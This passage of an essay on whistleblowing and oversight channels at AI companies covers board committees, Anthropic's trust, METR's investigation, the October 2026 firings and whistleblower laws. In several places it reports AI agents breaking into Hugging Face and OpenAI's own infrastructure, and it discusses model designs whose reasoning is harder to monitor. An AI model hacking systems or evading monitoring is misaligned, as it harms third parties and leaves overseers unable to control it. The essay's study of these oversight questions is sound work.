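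It is unclear whether the committee has ever halted or changed a release. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said it could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place, but he would not say whether it had ever intervened, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable for the details of a vulnerability but harder to justify for a count of interventions, which would help staff judge whether writing to the committee was worth the trouble.

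OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy does not list the committee among its routes for raising concerns. Anyone can still write to the committee's members, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did, but the policy does not specify who on the committee would have to answer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its check outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company and choose their own successors. The trust is meant to have five members. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four in late October: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to take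 a senior job at Anthropic.

The trust's main power is the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company described this right in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Trustees also advise management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that they can block some major decisions under terms the company had not disclosed.

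Nothing in this gives the trust a clear right to stop a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that such decisions go even to the board. If a trustee agreed with a worried researcher and management did not, the trustee might have to persuade the other trustees to put pressure on the directors or replace them. That could work against a persistently careless company, but it is a slow way to deal with a release planned for next week.

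The board's safety and risk committee is closer to those decisions. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with drug safety is relevant, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they may need somebody to interpret a technical dispute. If that person always comes from management, the committee has the same problem as Blue Bell's board.

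Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff one route to a director, which they can use when their complaint is about the officer who handles reports. The October 2024 version gave them no similar channel to the trustees. However, management was supposed to send both the board and the trust its reasoning, along with internal feedback, before deploying a model that needed stronger safeguards.

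The trust's power is also limited. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule it if the employees side with them. Employees would presumably do so through a special class of shares the company has created for them, which carries votes on a few matters.

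This could protect dissenters, because founders who wanted to override the trustees would first have to convince the people who know the models best. But employees also own stock whose value may depend on the next release, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023 without seeing the evidence against him. A researcher who persuades the trustees could still lose the vote among colleagues.

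## From staff to outside evaluators and researchers at other companies

Directors who can't judge a technical dispute, and don't want management to interpret it for them, can ask an independent evaluator, whose staff can read a model's logs and run their own tests. Evaluators normally can't stop a release, but their findings give a board, a customer or a regulator something specific to act on. They depend heavily on the developer's staff, because an outsider doesn't know which records exist or which ones matter.

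### How an evaluator gets information

Information reaches an evaluator in several ways, and the developer has some control over all of them.

| Route | What the evaluator gets | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Access to models, records or offices for a stated purpose | Refuse to sign or renew |
| Agreed scope | Answers to certain questions, about certain dates | Leave a subject out before work starts |
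| Named contact in the company | Help with finding data, understanding it and reaching the right people | Replace or dismiss the contact |
| Review before publication | Corrections of fact | Remove confidential material, as far as the contract allows |
| Informal talk between researchers | Doubts, rumours and questions that nobody put in the scope | Forbid it and punish it, though not reliably detect it |

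A developer can at any time turn down a new contract, reassign the employee who deals with the evaluator, or ban informal talk. Once a contract is signed, the developer usually can't change the scope or publication terms on its own. But it has most of the bargaining power before signing, because the evaluator needs access to the model and the developer can release it without an outside evaluation.

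Informal talk is probably the most important route for safety dissent. Managers who have dismissed a concern are unlikely to include it in an evaluator's scope, so an employee who wants the evaluator to look at it has to raise it informally. Employees also have the least protection when they raise concerns this way.

### METR's investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that OpenAI announced it would work with METR to assess "the model behavior observed during the incident". This is a narrower task, because a root cause investigation would normally also cover people's decisions.

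METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days. In their second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted.

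OpenAI responded to criticism by supplying more data, which suggests it was not determined to hide what its agents had done. METR praised OpenAI's openness and took no payment beyond about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of its investigation and its plans for repairs. METR was therefore well placed to explain why agents had joined the attack, but not to determine whether executives had ignored a warning about monitoring. The two employees had emailed executives months before the breach, and the public learned of their emails from a newspaper a month after METR published.

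OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. METR stated that OpenAI had not.

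METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledged that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR depended on OpenAI for future access rather than money. NASA's safety staff faced a cruder version of the same problem, since the organisation they checked also funded them.

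### Promises of more access

On 12 September Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch and his co-authors, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, help AI whistleblowers, and their article argues against self-regulation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them, calls Altman's statement a public commitment. In the words Koch quotes, however, Altman praises the idea but doesn't promise to carry it out.

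On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. An internal team to check that those controls work
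3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems

The fourth layer could help dissenters. If an evaluator reports directly to a board committee, an employee's concern can reach directors without first going through the executives who rejected it. That depends on whether employees may speak freely to the evaluator, who chooses the evaluator, and who decides what it may examine. Neither Mascellino's account nor *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions any rule on these points.

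The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### The dismissals

Koch says the three researchers were fired two days after the accord, which would be 1 October. Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring models by reading their reasoning and had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, another evaluator, and was also involved in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

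The three fired researchers published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company described a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what each person had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

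Later in October, the press reported more of the company's reasons. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Greenblatt in which they had turned on disappearing messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. At the end of the month, twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal.

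The case for OpenAI is that a company can't let each employee decide which of its secrets to share with outsiders. METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company remove confidential material before publication, a safeguard that a private chat lacks. Disappearing messages also destroy the record the company would need to find out what had leaked.

OpenAI had particular reason to worry about insiders. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The company may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Koch is too quick to charge that OpenAI broke its promise within days, because it can sincerely welcome evaluators and still dismiss someone who goes around the agreed procedure.

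**The case for the researchers.** Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with it. According to Korbak and colleagues, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was writing its internal policies while it was under way. Board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was discussing a possible agreement between companies. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni also says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If he reports this accurately, OpenAI's reason was as much about contact as about secrecy.

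Wang's case has little to do with evaluators. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of a story in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the story damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say they had no chance to answer it because OpenAI never raised it with them.

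### What could settle the dispute

OpenAI may have had both the "clear policies" it described and the unfinished ones the researchers described. A general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an investigator the company has invited in. OpenAI could help clarify this by releasing the policies, along with the dates when each took effect and when staff received it.

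The Signal chats are harder to judge because neither their dates nor their contents are public. Greenblatt was one of METR's three investigators, so a conversation with him about the agents' transcripts in mid-August could have been part of Korbak's work. A conversation in September about an unreleased model would be much harder to defend. People also use disappearing messages to protect secrets from thieves, so using them isn't in itself evidence of guilt. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. But the setting has also hurt the researchers, because they can't now produce the messages to show they were harmless.

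Other parts of the dispute should be easier to check. IT records would show when Wang asked for her access to be removed. The executives and directors who dealt with Balesni know what they approved. METR knows what Korbak told it and could say, without repeating it, whether any of it fell outside the agreed scope.

Until some of this evidence appears, it would be premature to call the firings retaliation or to accept OpenAI's assurance that they had nothing to do with safety. It is also unclear whether the firings stopped any warning. METR had published its report five weeks earlier, and the published accounts don't identify another concern that the three were trying to pass on when they lost their jobs.

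Future warnings are the more likely loss. Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work with outsiders as they used to. They have an obvious interest in making this claim, but it is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees know that OpenAI fired METR's main technical contact and has not publicly explained what he did wrong. A cautious researcher would conclude that saying less to METR is safer. An investigator could test this by counting staff contacts with evaluators before and after October, but there will be no record of warnings that staff decided not to send.

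### Secrets and outside checks

Some of what evaluators want to see could do harm if it were leaked or stolen. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a detailed account of how agents broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack. Rivals could learn from a model's design or its raw reasoning. Every additional person with access is another target for spies, and "employee-like access" would give outsiders the kind of access that a disloyal employee can abuse. Safety dissenters have worried about theft too, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in the memo he shared with OpenAI's board.

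But an evaluator that sees only what the company has selected can check little more than whether the selection is consistent. For example, METR twice found problems with the data from OpenAI, and each time OpenAI supplied more. With only the first set, METR would have published weaker conclusions.

The METR investigation also suggests that a company can protect most of its secrets while still allowing a thorough inspection. OpenAI let the investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but restricted what they could publish. But a company that can remove secrets from a report can also remove embarrassing findings, and readers have only the evaluator's word that it didn't.

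The conflict is sharper over subjects outside the evaluator's scope. Suppose one of the employees who had emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had wanted METR to know. The emails were confidential, and METR had no mandate to examine how executives had responded to warnings. The employee would have had to either keep quiet or break a rule, even though the information would have been useful to an investigator and of no use to a thief.

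### A concern that no single company can settle

Competition between developers also complicated Balesni's work. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions. Developers may find designs that work better but leave less readable reasoning. A company that gives up such a design on its own could fall behind its competitors, so a researcher who wants the industry to avoid these designs can't achieve that by persuading only their own executives.

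OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared the concern and said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Koch notes that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself says is harder to monitor. An executive can want a joint limit but be unwilling to accept one that applies only to their own company, so this need not be hypocrisy.

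To negotiate such a limit, staff have to talk to competitors about designs that their employers consider secret. Balesni and his colleagues argue that the effort can't succeed without extensive outside contact. They are probably right, but that makes prior permission more important, because a rival gains more from a careless remark than an evaluator does. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and those meetings could give researchers an authorised place for these discussions.

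### Terms of access

The researchers' letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules should list what staff may tell an evaluator without asking, what needs approval and what must never leave the company. They should also name an approver who answers within a day, since no list will cover an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. If the company changes the rules during an investigation, the new version should apply only from the day staff receive it.

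A log of contacts would help both sides. It could record the date, the people, the general subject and any files shared, and the messages could stay on a system that retains them. OpenAI could then have checked whether a conversation with Greenblatt belonged to the investigation, and the researchers could have shown that it did. The log would also help with old disputes. By Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the planning document six months before OpenAI fired him, and OpenAI called this a leak. A dated entry would show whether anyone had objected at the time.

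Managers could use the log as a list of dissenters, so someone outside the management line should keep it, perhaps on the staff of the board's safety committee. Employees should also be able to report a safety concern to the evaluator without creating an entry that managers can read. This exception would leave some contacts unrecorded, but without it the people with the most to report would have the strongest reason to avoid the evaluator.

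An appeal before dismissal would let accused employees hear the allegations against them. If a company suspects an employee of leaking, it can cut off their access the same day and keep paying them. It should then state the allegation and let the employee respond to someone who doesn't report to the executives involved. A company might reasonably withhold evidence from a suspected spy, but it could still show that evidence to the person hearing the appeal. This would cost a few weeks' salary, which is trivial for a company like OpenAI.

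Evaluators need protection too. Their contracts should let them speak to staff without a manager present, add questions during the work, and publish a list of subjects the company refused to let them examine. The evaluator should also send its full report to the board's safety committee before anyone redacts it. This adds little risk to confidentiality, because directors can already see confidential material. A multi-year contract would ease METR's worry that a critical report might lose it the next invitation, although the developer could still decline to renew.

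## From an individual employee to a government agency

An independent evaluator can publish its findings but can't force a company to act. A government agency sometimes can, and an employee can report to one without the company's permission. But the employer might punish the employee for it, and the law forbids that only if the report meets conditions that few engineers have had reason to look up.

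Anyone judging whether the law protects a report can ask five questions:

1. Does the law cover this person? It may leave out contractors, former staff or anyone outside the safety team.
2. Does it cover the subject? Most whistleblower laws protect reports of law-breaking, and only some protect reports of danger.
3. Does it cover the recipient? A law may protect a letter to an attorney general but not the same letter to a journalist.
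4. What does the employee have to prove, about the hazard and about the employer's motive?
5. Can the agency do anything about the hazard?

The first four questions concern the employee's job, and the fifth concerns the danger. An employee can win their job back under a law without anyone having looked into the danger.

### What each law covers

The table applies the questions to two California laws, the European Union's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

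| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Employees in any industry | Frontier developers' employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
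| Subject | A breach of a law or regulation | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's own rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act | A security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Recipient | Any government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The company's own channel or an authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
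| Proof | Reasonable cause to believe; the report contributed to the punishment | The same | Reasonable grounds to believe; the employer must justify the punishment | Reasonable belief; the report contributed to the punishment |
| Power over the hazard | Depends on the law broken | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines, demands for information, and restriction or withdrawal of a model | None of its own |
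| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection due from 2 August 2026 | A bill, in committee at the last recorded update in June 2026 |

Section 1102.5 covers a broad range of people, including a receptionist at an AI company, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also protects people who report danger, but it covers far fewer of them. An engineer who maintains the computers used to train a model may notice something alarming and still not be covered, because managing such risks isn't part of their job. A contractor hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses may not be covered either. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

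The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an Anthropic employee worried about a lawful military use of Claude could not rely on this part of the law.

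Under SB 53, companies must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them there too. But the section that protects employees who report dangers doesn't list that office as a recipient. Employees who tell the office about a breach of the law can still rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but they may have no protection if the danger they report breaks no law.

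None of the four laws lists an independent evaluator. Talking to METR or Redwood Research about safety would not by itself have allowed the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 to rely on any of them.

### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

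The quarterly rule makes it hard for directors of a large AI company to say, as Blue Bell's could, that nobody had told them about a danger, at least if an employee has used the channel. The monthly update has limited value because the law sets no deadline for a decision and gives the employee no appeal. A company could apparently write "still under review" every month until the model was on sale. The US nuclear regulator's own procedure includes both a deadline and an appeal.

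SB 53 does make retaliation easier to prove. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Section 1102.5 cases follow a similar rule. This helps dismissed employees because the company holds the personnel file. If the file is ambiguous, the employee loses under an ordinary burden of proof, but under this rule the company may lose. A court can also order temporary relief before trial, and must consider how the punishment might frighten other employees when it decides whether to do so.

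The state's power over the hazard itself is weaker. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the duties SB 53 places on developers, such as publishing a safety framework, complying with it and not misstating risks. That is a small sum for these companies, and the law does not let the attorney general halt a model. People outside the government can't yet tell how many employees have made reports, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the attorney general's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

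### The European route

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office opened a secure reporting tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, anonymously if they like, in any official EU language. Someone with no professional connection to a provider has to use a separate complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

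The Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened months before legal protection for its users began. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the whistleblower directive would begin to cover such reports. Until then, the Commission was inviting reports from people whose employers could still retaliate. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged this and stressed the tool's encryption.

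The directive is stronger than California's law on two points. First, an authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, or the danger to the public is imminent, the employee may go public and still be protected. Second, once the employee shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the directive presumes retaliation unless the employer justifies its actions.

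The AI Office could also do more about the danger itself than California's attorney general, since the Act provides for restricting or recalling a model. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but because each member state puts the directive into its own law, the researcher would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal in California under French or Irish employment law.

### The federal bill

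The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover the most kinds of danger and set no minimum number of casualties. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which was Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI. An employee who won would get their job back, double the back pay owed, and compensation. A company could not use an employment contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

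Sayidali and colleagues point out that the phrase "substantial and specific" danger has been in the law protecting federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. Courts have still been fairly demanding, asking how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A researcher with test results from a model due out next month could probably satisfy them, but one who fears what a model might do in three years would have a harder time.

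The bill protects someone who reports a company's *failure to respond appropriately* to such a danger, so an employee who goes to a senator before telling the company may have no failure to report. Employees who want the bill's protection would be wise to raise the danger internally first and keep the company's reply.

The bill would not give agencies any new powers over AI models. An employee could take a report to the "appropriate regulatory official", but the United States has no federal regulator with general authority over frontier AI. The Labor Department would handle a retaliation complaint and could order the employee's reinstatement, but this part of the law gives it no authority over the model.

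The Senate referred Grassley's bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025. It had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Employees can't rely on these protections until they become law.

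### A grave danger that breaks no law

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the main gap with the Hugging Face breach. They imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and told a government body. The real events were close to this, since two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring. Suppose one of them, dissatisfied with the reply, had written to California's attorney general.

Section 1102.5 would probably not have helped. Running a hacking test with poor monitoring is not obviously illegal, and there was no offence to report until the agents broke into another company.

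SB 53 might have protected the employee if their job included managing such risks. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has escaped its developer's control fits two of the three kinds of event the law covers. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring created a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the published accounts of the breach describe nothing on that scale. The employee's lawyer could reply that the law concerns the risk beforehand, and that a hacking agent loose on the internet might have done far worse. A court could accept either argument, so the employee would have to decide whether to report without knowing if the law would protect them.

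A better argument depends on what the company has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk of models getting around oversight inside the company, and a developer that breaks its framework breaks the law. If OpenAI's framework had promised monitoring that the tests lacked, the employee could have reported a violation, and section 1102.5 would have covered colleagues outside the safety team as well. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because employees have fewer violations to report when the framework promises less.

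The federal bill would have covered the employee much more clearly, because they had described a danger that executives had apparently not dealt with. New York's labour law already offers similar protection for reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception, since states mostly protect only reports of legal violations.

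Employees have less legal protection when they raise concerns about more ordinary harms, as the case of the OpenAI executive who opposed sexual conversations on ChatGPT shows. SB 53's definition of catastrophe doesn't cover harm to individual users. She might have had a claim under section 1102.5 if she had reasonably believed that weak safeguards against child-exploitation material broke the law, but not if she only thought the feature was unwise.

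A danger standard also has drawbacks. Employees disagree about danger far more than about whether a company filed a form, and a broad law could protect someone who sends trade secrets to a congressional office over a disagreement most colleagues would find silly. SB 53 limits this with a high threshold, but that threshold could exclude a danger that might kill forty people, which is surely worth an official's time. The federal bill's approach seems better because it restricts who may receive the information and requires the employee's belief to be reasonable.

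### How contracts kept people quiet

An employee may not know they have a legal right to report to a government agency, because the last document they signed required them to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox published the exit terms that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking his OpenAI equity. The terms banned departing staff from criticizing the company and from revealing that the ban existed.

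Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature doesn't prove he knew, because chief executives often sign documents without reading them closely. But employees deciding whether to sign their exit papers had no way to tell that the company wouldn't carry out the threat. OpenAI removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

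Kokotajlo and twelve others published the *Right to Warn* letter the next month. Six of the thirteen did not give their names, four of them still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. To stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using earned equity as a threat.
2. To set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
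3. To allow staff to discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. The second request was for an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent body, and SB 53 later required only the channel to directors. No American law discussed here grants the fourth request, though the European directive comes close when authorities fail to act.

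The fourth is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the person who wants to publish is the one who decides that other processes have failed. The letter would have been more persuasive if it had said who else might decide, or how long an employee should wait.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to tell it about contacts with the government, and to give up any right to a whistleblower reward. They also said the agreements banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that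 it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

The SEC was a clever choice of recipient because, although it has no particular responsibility for AI safety, it has a rule against impeding people from contacting it about possible securities violations. It had enforced that rule against a private company the year before. The complainants didn't have to prove that any model was dangerous, or even that OpenAI had silenced anyone, because a contract's wording alone can break the rule. Shane Jones had similarly adapted his warning for the Federal Trade Commission. The drawback is that the SEC could have made OpenAI rewrite its contracts without considering what employees wanted to warn about. The SEC is not known to have made any public finding on the complaint.

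OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive exit agreements as a reason for the federal bill. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain lawful and necessary. A federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so the gap described above appears here too.

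### The Titan submersible

A report can get lost even after it reaches the government. The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 while diving to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. A senior employee of its operator, OceanGate, had complained to a federal agency more than five years earlier.

Michigan Public (2025) identifies him as David Lochridge. The fullest account, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), calls him only the director of marine operations. In January 2018 he inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wrote that nobody should use the vessel in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. He also wanted more testing of the carbon-fibre hull.

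The next day Lochridge argued his case for two hours with Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, and other managers. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that their views on how to proceed were now "fundamentally opposite". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, writing that the two men were at an impasse over the hull and that dismissal was the only option. The letter is written evidence from the employer that connects the firing to his objection, a connection nobody can establish in many disputed dismissals.

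On 6 February Lochridge complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects seamen from retaliation over maritime safety. His case may have been weak on the third of the five questions, because the Act mainly protects people who have reported a violation to the Coast Guard or another federal agency, or are about to, and Lochridge had objected inside the company. OSHA never decided whether his internal objection counted.

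OSHA was responsible for finding out whether OceanGate had retaliated, while the Coast Guard had authority over vessels. On 26 February an OSHA investigator emailed the case to a Coast Guard officer who had once handled such complaints as a side duty but no longer did. Coast Guard investigators later searched the records and concluded that the officer never received the email. They found that the officer had received other OSHA emails before and after that date and had forwarded them to the right colleague. It remains unexplained why this one failed to arrive. The finding clears an officer of the investigators' own agency, though OSHA did supply a copy of the email it sent.

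The questions used for Challenger also apply here. OSHA sent the warning, but it didn't arrive, and because nobody was required to answer it, the lack of a reply alarmed no one. The search found only one later message that mentioned the case, from August 2019, when OSHA sent the Coast Guard two lists of cases. One list showed the OceanGate complaint as open and the other showed it as settled. The Coast Guard took no action.

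Meanwhile, OceanGate sued Lochridge in June 2018. Among other things, it accused him of breaching his agreement with the company by giving confidential information to OSHA. The investigator told the Coast Guard board that the lawsuit was "a big red flag". Both sides sent their evidence, but he had a large backlog and never began investigating. Washington, the company's home state, had no law at the time against suits meant to intimidate critics, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015 and legislators didn't replace it until 2021.

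Lochridge withdrew his complaint on 13 December 2018, 310 days after filing it. He cited the emotional toll and the lack of progress, and said that he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end. The federal AI bill would let employees take their cases to court after 180 days, but that right would have done little for Lochridge, who was already paying to defend one lawsuit. The Labor Department usually gives such complaints to OSHA, so those from AI employees could end up in the same queue as his.

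In the terms used for Challenger, the warning went to someone without authority, and the company's lawsuit then helped to end the complaint. The warning stopped at the email of 26 February and got no closer to anyone who could inspect the vessel. Lochridge confirmed that he had not contacted the Coast Guard himself. Doing so would have given the warning a second route, but he could reasonably have assumed that one federal agency would tell another.

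The Coast Guard board called the episode a missed opportunity and faulted the lack of a timely OSHA investigation and the poor coordination between the agencies. It thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the regulations or give up its Titanic plans. That is uncertain, because OceanGate scrapped the hull Lochridge criticised after it cracked in 2019, and the one that imploded was a replacement, also made of carbon fibre. The board also found that the Coast Guard had little expertise in submersibles and no headquarters contact for them, so even an officer who received the email might not have known what to do with it.

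Lochridge's complaint was not the only warning. In 2017 a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate told its managers that they were breaking the rules. The reservist said Rush replied that he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem. A later director of engineering had more effect. In 2019 he refused to approve dives to the Titanic in the first hull, and Rush scheduled more tests, in which a pilot found the crack. Rush had wanted the director's approval, whereas Lochridge could only advise.

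OSHA now sends every complaint under the Act to a group mailbox that Coast Guard staff monitor around the clock, and the Coast Guard has procedures for tracking them. The board also recommended a written agreement on sharing evidence, including what to do when the Coast Guard must step in while OSHA's case is still open. That would deal with the worst feature of the old arrangement, which was that safety concerns had to wait until the employment case was resolved.

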